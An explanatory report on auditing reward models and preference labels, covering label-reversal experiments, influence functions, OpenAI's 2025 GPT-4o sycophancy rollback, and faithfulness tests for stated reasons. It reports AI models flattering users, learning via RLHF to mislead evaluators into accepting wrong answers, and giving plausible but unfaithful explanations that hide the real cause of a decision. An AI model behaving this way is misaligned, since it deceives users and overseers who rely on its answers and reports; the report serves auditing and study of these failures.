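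With the original labels, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right. Guessing would have got 25%, so the model had learned to favour unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps, it got 46.2% right, and its results on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

This is stronger evidence than a coefficient, because the researchers changed the labels and the reward model changed with them. It doesn't explain why users voted as they did. They may have wanted the content, been testing the models' limits or resented a lecture. The improved reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't tune a language model against the new scores. Swapping labels also replaces the users' judgement with the researchers', so a developer that does this should disclose which votes it reversed.

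### Preferences as written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write down the principles that the labels seem to follow. This reverses constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles.

The language model reads one pair of answers and the annotator's choice, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For every pair in the dataset, the model then decides which answer each remaining principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant. Principles stay if they help to predict the choices and are relevant to at least 10% of pairs, and the best few form a "constitution". To test the constitution, a model uses it to predict choices in pairs that were not used to write it.

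This check can mislead because the predicting model's existing preferences may already match the annotators'. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general requests, GPT-4o agreed with most annotators without a constitution, and adding one brought no improvement. The researchers therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one drawn from just 65 pairs. A short list of principles can therefore contain real information about labels, but good predictions on ordinary data may owe little to the list, so an auditor should always check how well the model predicts without it.

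The same group tested 400 candidate principles for signs of bias. One was to prefer responses that take a definitive stance without nuance. Where it was relevant, it predicted 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 49% on PRISM, which is no better than chance. Another was to prefer numbered lists. It predicted 73% of the relevant choices on AlpacaEval, but only 12% of pairs were relevant.

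Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest preferences from each method on each dataset. Of the 50 features from their own autoencoder, 43 were statistically significant predictors, against 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question directly, and did not capture the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where eight principles and four features were significant when both sets were included in one regression. The autoencoder is the better choice when the dataset is large and the auditor fears it contains something unexpected. A few dozen comparisons by specialists are too few to train an autoencoder, and written principles are also easier to show to a patient or a judge.

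### Scoring every possible word

An auditor who has the reward model but not the labels can give it answers and compare the scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and each vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

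The results differed even between reward models from the same developer. One, built on Google's Gemma 2, gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and its lowest mainly to violent words and slurs. Another, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, gave its highest scores to versions of "freedom" and its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals".

The wording of the question mattered too. Many tokens scored poorly both when the question asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst, and a few, including the evasive "depends", scored well on both. If the reward models had simply ranked words from bad to good, the second question would have reversed the ranking from the first. In nine of the ten models, the scores for "best" separated positive words more finely than negative ones. An auditor of a lending model should therefore test reasons for approval and reasons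 for refusal separately, since good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other.

The researchers compared the scores with human rankings from a website where 12,515 people had chosen between pairs drawn from more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and, on average, 6,591st in the reward models' rankings, though the website's volunteers are not a representative sample. A search for short phrases with very low scores found "Jews" both as an answer to what the greatest thing is and as an answer to what the worst thing is. Low scores on both questions suggest that the models penalize the mention of the group, whatever is claimed about it. The researchers suspect that group names appear disproportionately often in answers that annotators rejected as harmful, but this is hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented.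 Finding out whether such scores lead to worse decisions about members of a group requires testing the decisions themselves.

Few people ask a model to judge existence in one word, and Movva and colleagues doubt that these results extend to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer replies with very high scores and found similar patterns, but many of those replies were ungrammatical strings full of emojis, which the KL penalty makes a tuned model unlikely to write. The study is more useful for finding replies that a reward model scores strangely than for predicting how a patient summary will read.

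*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary use. It measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems persist with length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The order of answers and the style of particular models also affected scores.

### What the reward model inherits from its base model

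In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up with 54 versions of the question, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models from which developers had built the reward models, and little of it to annotators. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same labels and settings. The Llama versions gave higher scores than the Gemma versions to words about achievement and freedom, and lower scores to words about love and relationships.

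The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. More labels helped, but offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves the base model's abilities.

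An auditor who finds a preference in a reward model therefore can't assume it came from the annotators. If the labels are available, the auditor can train two reward models on them, starting from different base models. A preference that appears in both is more likely to come from the labels, though the two base models could also share it.

### Reward models built on sparse features

Instead of interpreting a finished reward model, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one whose score is a sum of features. Their design, SARM, takes a Llama 3 model and trains a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer, using general text. It then discards the layers above and calculates the score directly from the features:

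r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each z is the strength of one feature in the answer, and each w is a weight learned from preference labels. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, M is 65,536, and at most 192 features are active at once. Since only differences between scores matter, the useful quantity for an auditor is the gap between two answers, which divides exactly among the features:

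r(A) − r(B) = Σ wᵢ·(zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B))

If a feature for firm recommendations had a weight of 0.2 and were stronger by 3 in answer A, it would contribute 0.6 to the gap.

Developers can also edit the weights. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, safe answers to safety prompts scored higher, while other scores barely changed. The design did not reduce accuracy in the largest version, which scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model built from a Llama model of the same size and trained on the same public labels.

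A bank or hospital can't add this design to a model it has bought, because the developer has to train the reward model that way. *SteerRM* (2026) avoids retraining by applying existing autoencoders to finished reward models to find and suppress features related to formatting. But features fitted afterwards leave a small part of the variation in scores unexplained because the autoencoder loses some information, according to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models.

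SARM's exact arithmetic can also give false confidence, because the features still need names. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "Ethical considerations". The sentences that activate it include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, a suggestion to discuss equality and respect, and "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor who read only the name might report that the reward model had rewarded an ethical point when it had rewarded a polite closing line.

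The feature descriptions in *What's In My Human Feedback?* are also imprecise. The average correlation between a feature's values and the labels assigned from its description was only 0.33. Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading response pairs across the feature's whole range. If someone may challenge the decision, the auditor should keep those pairs with the report.

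### When a plausible reason is the wrong one

On Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points of win rate. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice rather than environmentalism itself. About 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, the user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes for the planet's sake. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

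The regression can't make that distinction because it uses only features of the answers, not of the prompts. The hospital would have the same problem. Clinicians might welcome a firm recommendation when the record is complete and distrust it when the record is thin, yet the regression would give one coefficient for both cases. An auditor could add a measure of the record's completeness, and the product of that measure and the firmness feature, to see whether the effect of firmness changes with completeness.

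Features can also track something that merely accompanies the quality of interest. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) found on further checks that features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad mostly separated finished solutions from unfinished ones. Of the good examples, 99% had a final answer in a box, against 69% of the bad ones. A feature called "careful reasoning" in a credit model might likewise respond only to a tidy concluding paragraph.

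*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the answers it scored. Given two answers with different scores, the system proposes a reason for the gap, such as a concrete example in the higher-scoring one. It then adds an example to the lower-scoring answer and removes the one in the higher-scoring answer, changing as little else as possible. If the reason is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

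Most proposed reasons fail this test. GPT-4o's reasons passed in both directions 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Reasons from explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of earlier tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. A pass isn't conclusive, because a rewrite can change something by accident. Still, anyone who can query a reward model can run the test, and an auditor shouldn't accept a fluent explanation of a score without it.

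The test examines the reward model rather than the annotators whose choices trained it. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, and that none of them necessarily describes how the annotators decided. To find out whether firmness itself swayed the hospital's annotators, the auditor would need to have people like them choose between two summaries that differ only in the ending. Correlation may be enough to predict what a reward model will learn, because the model learns from the same correlations.

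### With the labels, the reward model or neither

An auditor with the labels should start with the sparse autoencoder, or with written principles if there are few pairs, and then read the examples behind any feature that could affect the decision. If the auditor has only the reward model, the most useful approach is to rewrite realistic answers from the relevant field and compare their scores. Scoring single words as well takes little extra work and may expose problems nobody would have thought to test for, such as low scores for the names of groups. An auditor with both the labels and the reward model can check whether a preference in the labels carried over to the reward model, and whether the reward model has preferences that the labels don't explain.

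Most banks and hospitals will have neither. If the model's weights are public, along with those of the version before tuning, an auditor can calculate the same kind of implied score as for a DPO model, from the logarithm of the ratio between the two versions' probabilities. Christian and colleagues weight it so that replies neither version would ever produce don't dominate the results:

score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

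Here p is the reply's probability before tuning and q is its probability afterwards. A word that rises from 1% to 10% has a log ratio of 2.3 and a weighted score of about 0.13. A word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a larger log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of about 0.0000035. When the researchers deliberately trained a model to favour ten words associated with authority, this measure recovered them better than the alternatives they tried. But the measure reflects everything that changed between the two versions, including any training on written answers or automatic checks.

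When a deployer can reach a model only through the developer's service, public datasets can suggest which habits to test for, but they conflict too much to replace the developer's own labels. The deployer can instead ask the developer to run the analysis and share the feature descriptions, their fidelity scores and the coefficients, none of which has to identify an annotator or reveal a user's conversation. It should also ask for a sample of the underlying pairs from its own field, with personal details removed, because the descriptions alone are too imprecise to rely on.

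## Tracing a behaviour back to particular judgements

Analysing a whole dataset shows what annotators tended to reward. An investigator may also need to start from a behaviour and look for the judgements behind it. If the hospital's model ends almost every summary firmly, the investigator would need to find out which labels caused this and whether the model would still do it without them.

The most direct way to test whether a label contributed to a behaviour is to remove the label, train the model again and compare the results. Repeating this for each of several hundred thousand labels would take too much computation, so researchers train the model once and use influence functions to estimate what removing each label would change.

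### The effect of one label

The loss ℓ(x, θ) measures how badly a reward model with internal numbers θ predicts label x. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss over all n labels, L(θ), as low as possible. Now suppose that one label, x, is given a small extra weight, ε.

1. The best θ is now the one that minimises L(θ) + ε·ℓ(x, θ).
2. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so ∇L(θ) + ε·∇ℓ(x, θ) = 0. The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to each number in θ.
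3. If ε rises slightly above zero, θ has to move to keep that sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H·(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(x) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, which measures how quickly the slope of L changes as θ moves.
4. Solving for dθ/dε gives the influence function:

I(x) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x)

The slope ∇ℓ(x) determines how the label pushes the parameters θ, and H, the curvature of the average loss over all the labels, limits how far they move. Removing a label from the average corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in θ is −I(x)/n.

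An auditor usually cares about behaviour, not about θ itself. The second version of the formula therefore measures the effect on some quantity f, such as the model's loss on a chosen set of test comparisons:

I_f(x) = −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(x)

I_f(x) is the sum of each change in θ multiplied by its effect on f. If it is positive, giving label x more weight would make the model worse on the test set.

### Ten labels and one parameter

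Suppose ten annotators each compare a longer answer with a shorter one, and seven prefer the longer. The reward model has one adjustable number, θ, the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's. The best fit makes the predicted share of annotators who prefer the longer answer, σ(θ), equal to the actual share, 0.7, so θ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847.

A label for the longer answer has the loss −ln σ(θ), whose slope is −(1 − 0.7) = −0.3. The Hessian is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The label's influence is therefore 0.3/0.21 ≈ 1.43, and the formula predicts that removing it will change θ by −1.43/10 = −0.143. Refitting the model to the remaining nine labels gives θ = ln(6/3) ≈ 0.693, a change of −0.154.

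The gap arises because the formula extends a straight line from the point where all ten labels count fully. Removing a label also removes its share of the resistance. With resistance from nine labels instead of ten, the prediction would be −0.159. But as θ falls, the resistance from each remaining label rises from 0.21 to 0.22, so the true change is −0.154. With 1,000 labels split 700 to 300, the formula's error for one label would be less than 0.1%.

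| Labels removed | Predicted change in θ | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| One of the seven for the longer answer | −0.143 | −0.154 |
| One of the three for the shorter answer | +0.333 | +0.405 |
| Three of the seven | −0.429 | −0.560 |
| All three for the shorter answer | +1.000 | No finite value |

A minority label has more than twice the influence of a majority label because the model predicts it less well. The formula gives it the same influence whether it is a careless click or the only expert opinion in the set. The last row shows that adding up individual influences can mislead. Without any labels for the shorter answer, the model can always improve its fit by raising θ further, so the true change has no limit.

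### Finding biased labels in a reward model

In the example, H is a single number, but the method is harder to apply to large reward models. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies it to a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. That reward model had about 42 million adjustable numbers, so H would have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries. Min, Lee and colleagues approximated H⁻¹ and compressed the list of slopes for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, which large networks may not do.

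The researchers planted biased labels in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one experiment they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, as scored by two language models. They then ranked every label by its influence on a test set in which the better answers were short in the first experiment and not sycophantic in the second.

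The ranking had an AUC of 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. AUC here is the chance that a reversed label ranks as more suspicious than an untouched one. Four other ways of scoring the labels, based on the model's confidence or on how unusual a pair looked, had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.62. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions also caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did by reading the pairs.

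An AUC of 0.8 still leaves an auditor with many false alarms. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, the method also had to flag about 34% of the untouched ones. Untouched labels far outnumber reversed ones, so only about one in 7 flagged labels had been reversed. For sycophancy, the share was about one in 16, compared with one in 24 for labels picked at random. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since some untouched labels may have been biased to begin with.

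Min and colleagues looked for such labels in the original, unreversed data. Four people, two of them from the research team, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs without seeing the existing labels. They disagreed with 47 of the labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs a tie. In 100 random pairs, they disagreed with 13 labels. The result for sycophancy was less clear, with 55 disagreements among the suspicious pairs and 33 among the random ones. These results support having someone recheck flagged labels, but not deleting them automatically.

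Medical data may be harder still. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports detecting over 90% of the wrong labels in a set of handwritten digits, with under 1% false alarms. On chest X-rays, wrong labels had higher influence scores on average than correct ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped much more than they did for the digits.

### Why the test set determines what an auditor finds

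An influence score is meaningful only relative to a test set. Suppose the auditor of the ten labels adds one test pair, for which a specialist preferred the shorter answer. The slope of the test loss is then 0.7, so a label for the longer answer has an influence of 0.7 × 1.43 = +1.0 and counts as harmful. If the specialist had preferred the longer answer, the slope would be −0.3, and the same label would score −0.43 and count as helpful, even though the ten annotators had done nothing different.

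The same reversal appeared in the length experiment. When Min and colleagues replaced the test set of short winners with one of long winners, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. This is much worse than guessing, because the method now ranked labels favouring shorter answers as suspicious. A test set of short winners from HelpSteer2, a dataset with different kinds of prompts and answers, gave 0.620. An auditor therefore needs test comparisons that reflect the right standard and resemble the training data.

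In these experiments, about 50 test pairs were enough to detect either bias. A hospital could ask its own specialists to judge 50 pairs of patient summaries, and a cooperative developer could then rank its labels by how far they pull the model away from the specialists' choices. The ranking would help identify annotators who disagreed with these specialists, but the specialists could be wrong, and another hospital's panel might flag different labels.

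Correcting flagged labels can also make a reward model less accurate on some pairs. When the researchers reversed the most suspicious labels and retrained, the reward model's accuracy rose from 56% to 72% on test pairs with a less sycophantic winner, but fell from 74% to 68% on pairs with a more sycophantic winner. Agreeing with the user is sometimes correct, and a correction aimed at flattery can penalise that too. The equivalent results for length are hard to interpret, because the reported accuracies imply that even a reward model trained on the unaltered labels chose correctly in only 49% of all test pairs, no better than guessing.

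### From the reward model to the tuned model

A label can strongly affect the reward model while barely changing what users see. In the ten-label example, suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. At the theoretical optimum, removing one of the seven labels for the longer answer lowers the odds of that answer from about 4,800 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1, but its probability falls only from 99.98% to 99.90%. If the ten labels had split five to five, removing one for the longer answer would cut its probability from 50% to about 10%. The changes in θ are similar in the two cases, −0.154 and −0.223, so an investigator who examined only the reward model would miss how much more the second removal changes the answers users see.

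The influence formula also assumes a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own. Hu and Wu (2025) explain in *A Snapshot of Influence* that each example changes the model, which then generates different examples. They measured influence within one round of training by comparing the direction in which each example pushes the model with the direction that would improve some target.

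*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed the effects of training examples over several rounds. In a simulated moon landing, some examples that looked harmful within a single round helped in the long run. The researchers also separated an example's effect on later updates from its effect on later data, and the effect on updates accounted for nearly all of what they could predict. Their predictions were weak, however. In two control tasks, over only two rounds, their estimates had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real effect of removing groups of examples and retraining. A simpler comparison of slopes had correlations of 0.06 and 0.14.

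Even a perfect version of this method would not trace a behaviour back to the annotators, because its training examples are answers that the model wrote and the reward model scored. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar method to language models. It also scores the model's own attempts, and its results depend on the quality of the reference examples. To reach a human judgement, an investigator would have to find the influential answers and then the labels that gave those answers their scores, and the errors of both steps would accumulate. DPO is easier to trace because the preference labels enter the language model's training directly.

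### When tuning enlarges a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, avoid tracing single labels and ask which patterns of judgement will make a tuned model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Some possible answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. With β as the strength of the penalty, as before (their own β is its inverse), the share of agreeing answers changes by:

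p(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before tuning, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Tuning therefore increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

If tuning is weak, this reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues then connect the scores to the annotators. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, they take the share q of annotators who would prefer the agreeing one, convert it to ln(q/(1 − q)), and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' choices, weak tuning makes the model more sycophantic when this average is positive and less sycophantic when it is negative. Pairs in which both answers agree with the user, or both correct the user,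 don't affect the result.

The average can be negative even when annotators prefer most of the agreeing answers to the correction. Suppose there are ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correcting answer. Annotators prefer eight of the agreeing answers to the correction by 60:40, but prefer the correction to the other two by 99:1, perhaps because those two are dangerous. The average is (8 × 0.405 − 2 × 4.595)/10 ≈ −0.59, so weak tuning reduces agreement. With β = 10, an agreement rate of 50% would fall to 49%.

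Developers typically tune much more strongly than that. With β = 0.1, the two dangerous answers almost disappear, the eight mildly popular ones become more common, and agreement rises to 98%. An auditor who checked only the average scores would have predicted a fall. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since their exact condition depends more heavily on the highest-scoring answers as tuning gets stronger.

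They also suggest that a starting model confident of the facts is largely protected, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. However, strong tuning can make even a rare answer common, as in the hospital example.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers took a set of factual questions, each with a false belief attached. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, considering more candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

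These experiments begin with finished reward models, so they support the second half of the argument, from scores to behaviour. The first half, from annotators to scores, depends on the mathematics, which assumes unlimited labels and a perfectly fitted reward model. Reward models also inherit a lot from their base models, so some of the measured tilt could come from those rather than from the annotators.

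Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when someone uses the thumbs-up button in a chat product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

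The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users rate one answer without comparing it with another, so these ratings are not preference labels. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

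Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. The combined model also did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good, and later called that decision wrong. The trial with users was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to pass.

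*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the behaviour to an update that had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account more cautiously gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes "may have played a part". It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI could attribute the behaviour to the update with confidence because the previous version behaved better. It did not estimate how much each change contributed, report retraining a version without the thumbs-up signal, or identify particular votes. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that user approval contributed, but they cannot tell how much.

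A year later the company traced a more trivial habit further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) concerns models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Investigators then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

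The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, at nearly the same relative rate during training. OpenAI attributes this partly to a loop in which the model's own answers became examples for later training. The company removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and acquired the habit too. This trace is much better than the one from 2025 because it compares rewards on matched answers and follows the behaviour over time, but it still ends at a reward signal. Someone tracing the behaviour to human judgements would want to know whether people, a model or a written rule had made that signal favour creatures, and the published account does not explain this.

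### Removing the suspected examples and retraining

An investigator who has the training data can test a suspected cause by changing the data and training again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this with OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

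For each of 150 prompts, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity for an answer generated before DPO and one generated after it, then averaged the differences between the two. They also calculated the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each preference pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the average. In the top pairs, the chosen answer typically complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused.

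Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had generated the data, and leaving out what the four worst models produced cut the behaviour by 84%. This is strong evidence of a cause, although it links the behaviour to data that models generated and not to a group of annotators.

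Other behaviours have proved much harder to remove. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee briefly trained a later OLMo model on 25,000 written examples and studied seven habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, including an influence function, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random, with refusing harmful requests the clear exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say it any less.

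Training on coding problems alone also brought out the seven habits to some extent, except that refusals did not increase. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of them as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any training in answering questions would bring it out. Their experiment used a reduced training run on written answers, so the result may not carry over to preference labels. But it suggests that asking which judgements caused a behaviour sometimes has no good answer. If the hospital's model ends its summaries firmly because assistants in its earlier training text usually did, no small group of labels caused the habit, but a ranking of the labels would still put some at the top.

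Which method works best also varies between experiments. Influence functions were better than language-model judges at finding the planted labels in HH-RLHF. In a test by Rosser and Lee that mixed 6,000 risky financial examples with 6,000 harmless ones, a language model that read each example found 97% of the risky ones, while an influence function found 71%. Any method's ranking of training examples should therefore be checked by retraining the model without the highest-ranked examples and comparing it with a model retrained after random removals.

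### Matching an output to training text

A quicker approach is to search the training data for the wording of the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models. It finds long passages of uncommon words in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows up to ten documents containing each passage. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from preference training, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

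A bank could use such a match to trace a phrase in a loan recommendation to a particular lending guide. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as support for it. The model might have produced the same phrase without that document, and an example with no words in common might have mattered more. If the match is in a preference pair, the investigator also has to check whether the phrase was in the chosen answer or the rejected one.

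Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. A changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. A paraphrased medical guideline would probably cause the same problem.

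### What each level of access permits

An investigator who has the training data, the weights and the intermediate versions can propose a cause and test it by retraining. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this approach on Tülu 3, another model with public data. They traced odd behaviours to accidental patterns in the written examples used for fine-tuning, such as a style of question that nearly always came with one kind of answer. When a bank or hospital needs this kind of investigation, the developer usually does the work or lets an outside auditor do it on the developer's premises.

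An investigator who has only weights can't search for the responsible labels. Two other tests are possible, but only if the weights include a version from before preference training as well as the final one. The first is to compare the versions, which can show at which stage a behaviour appeared. OLMo 2 refused the harmful requests before DPO and complied afterwards, which pointed to the preference data before anyone had read a pair. The second is to tune the earlier version on new labels that favour firm endings. If the same habit appeared, that would show that such labels can produce it, but not that the developer's labels did.

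Someone who pays for access to a model's outputs can still find behaviours that nobody has reported. Murray and colleagues built a tool for this called SURF. The user describes an unwanted behaviour, and one language model writes hundreds of prompts that combine features such as a topic, a tone or a format. Another model scores the replies, and SURF then concentrates on the features that led to the worst replies. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Failures like this often persisted when the prompt was reworded. A bank could search the same way for loan files in which a small, irrelevant detail changes the recommendation.

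Such a search identifies what triggers a behaviour, but its cause in training remains a guess. The bank can find out when the model's behaviour changed by regularly running the same saved files through it. If the recommendations change suddenly, the bank can ask the developer what it altered. The bank may have to ask, because developers do not always explain their updates. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance and that its release notes had said too little about the changes.

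## Testing whether the model's stated reasons are the real ones

Few banks or hospitals can get the records needed to trace a model's behaviour to its source. They can more easily ask the model why it gave an answer, which takes seconds, needs no help from the developer and produces a paragraph that a loan officer can paste into a letter. But the model generates that paragraph the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the process ensures that it matches the cause of the decision. An explanation is faithful only if it names the factors that produced the output.

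In *Community Perspective*, an interview published by the research fellowship programme AI2050, Harvard computer scientist Hima Lakkaraju says doctors find models' explanations convincing because they cite the features a doctor would have used. Yet changing the values of those features can leave the output the same. Lakkaraju isn't surprised, since models can learn from medical literature what a doctor would cite, and from human preferences what people like to hear.

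### How preference training can reward persuasion

An annotator who compares two explanations can judge whether each sounds reasonable but can't see what drove the decision. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. One explanation cites the postcode, the other cites the ratio of debt to income, and 80% of annotators prefer the second because it sounds like proper lending. If the model was equally likely to give either explanation before tuning, the optimally tuned model with β = 0.1 would cite the debt ratio over 99.99% of the time. The postcode could still be driving the refusals, even though every annotator answered honestly.

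Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Tuning raised their approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before tuning and 70.2% after.

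The result was similar in programming, where the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models there were rewarded for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

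These were small models, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. Later work suggests that larger models do better, but that a convincing explanation can still be false. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompting the models with a structure based on rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less likely to change the decision.

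### Changing one fact and reading the reasons

A deployer can test stated reasons without access to the model's internals:

1. Run a file through the model and save the decision and the reasons.
2. Change one fact, hold everything else fixed, and run the file again.
3. Record whether the decision changed.
4. If it changed, check whether either set of reasons cites that fact.

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 loan files through the model twice, changing only the applicant's name. The decision changes in 60 files, and the model's stated reasons mention the name in 6 of those, so the disclosure rate is 6/60, or 10%. The rate excludes the other 940 files because the test found no influence to disclose in them, but they are still useful for comparison. If their reasons also mention the name 10% of the time, the bank can't infer from a mention whether the name affected the decision.

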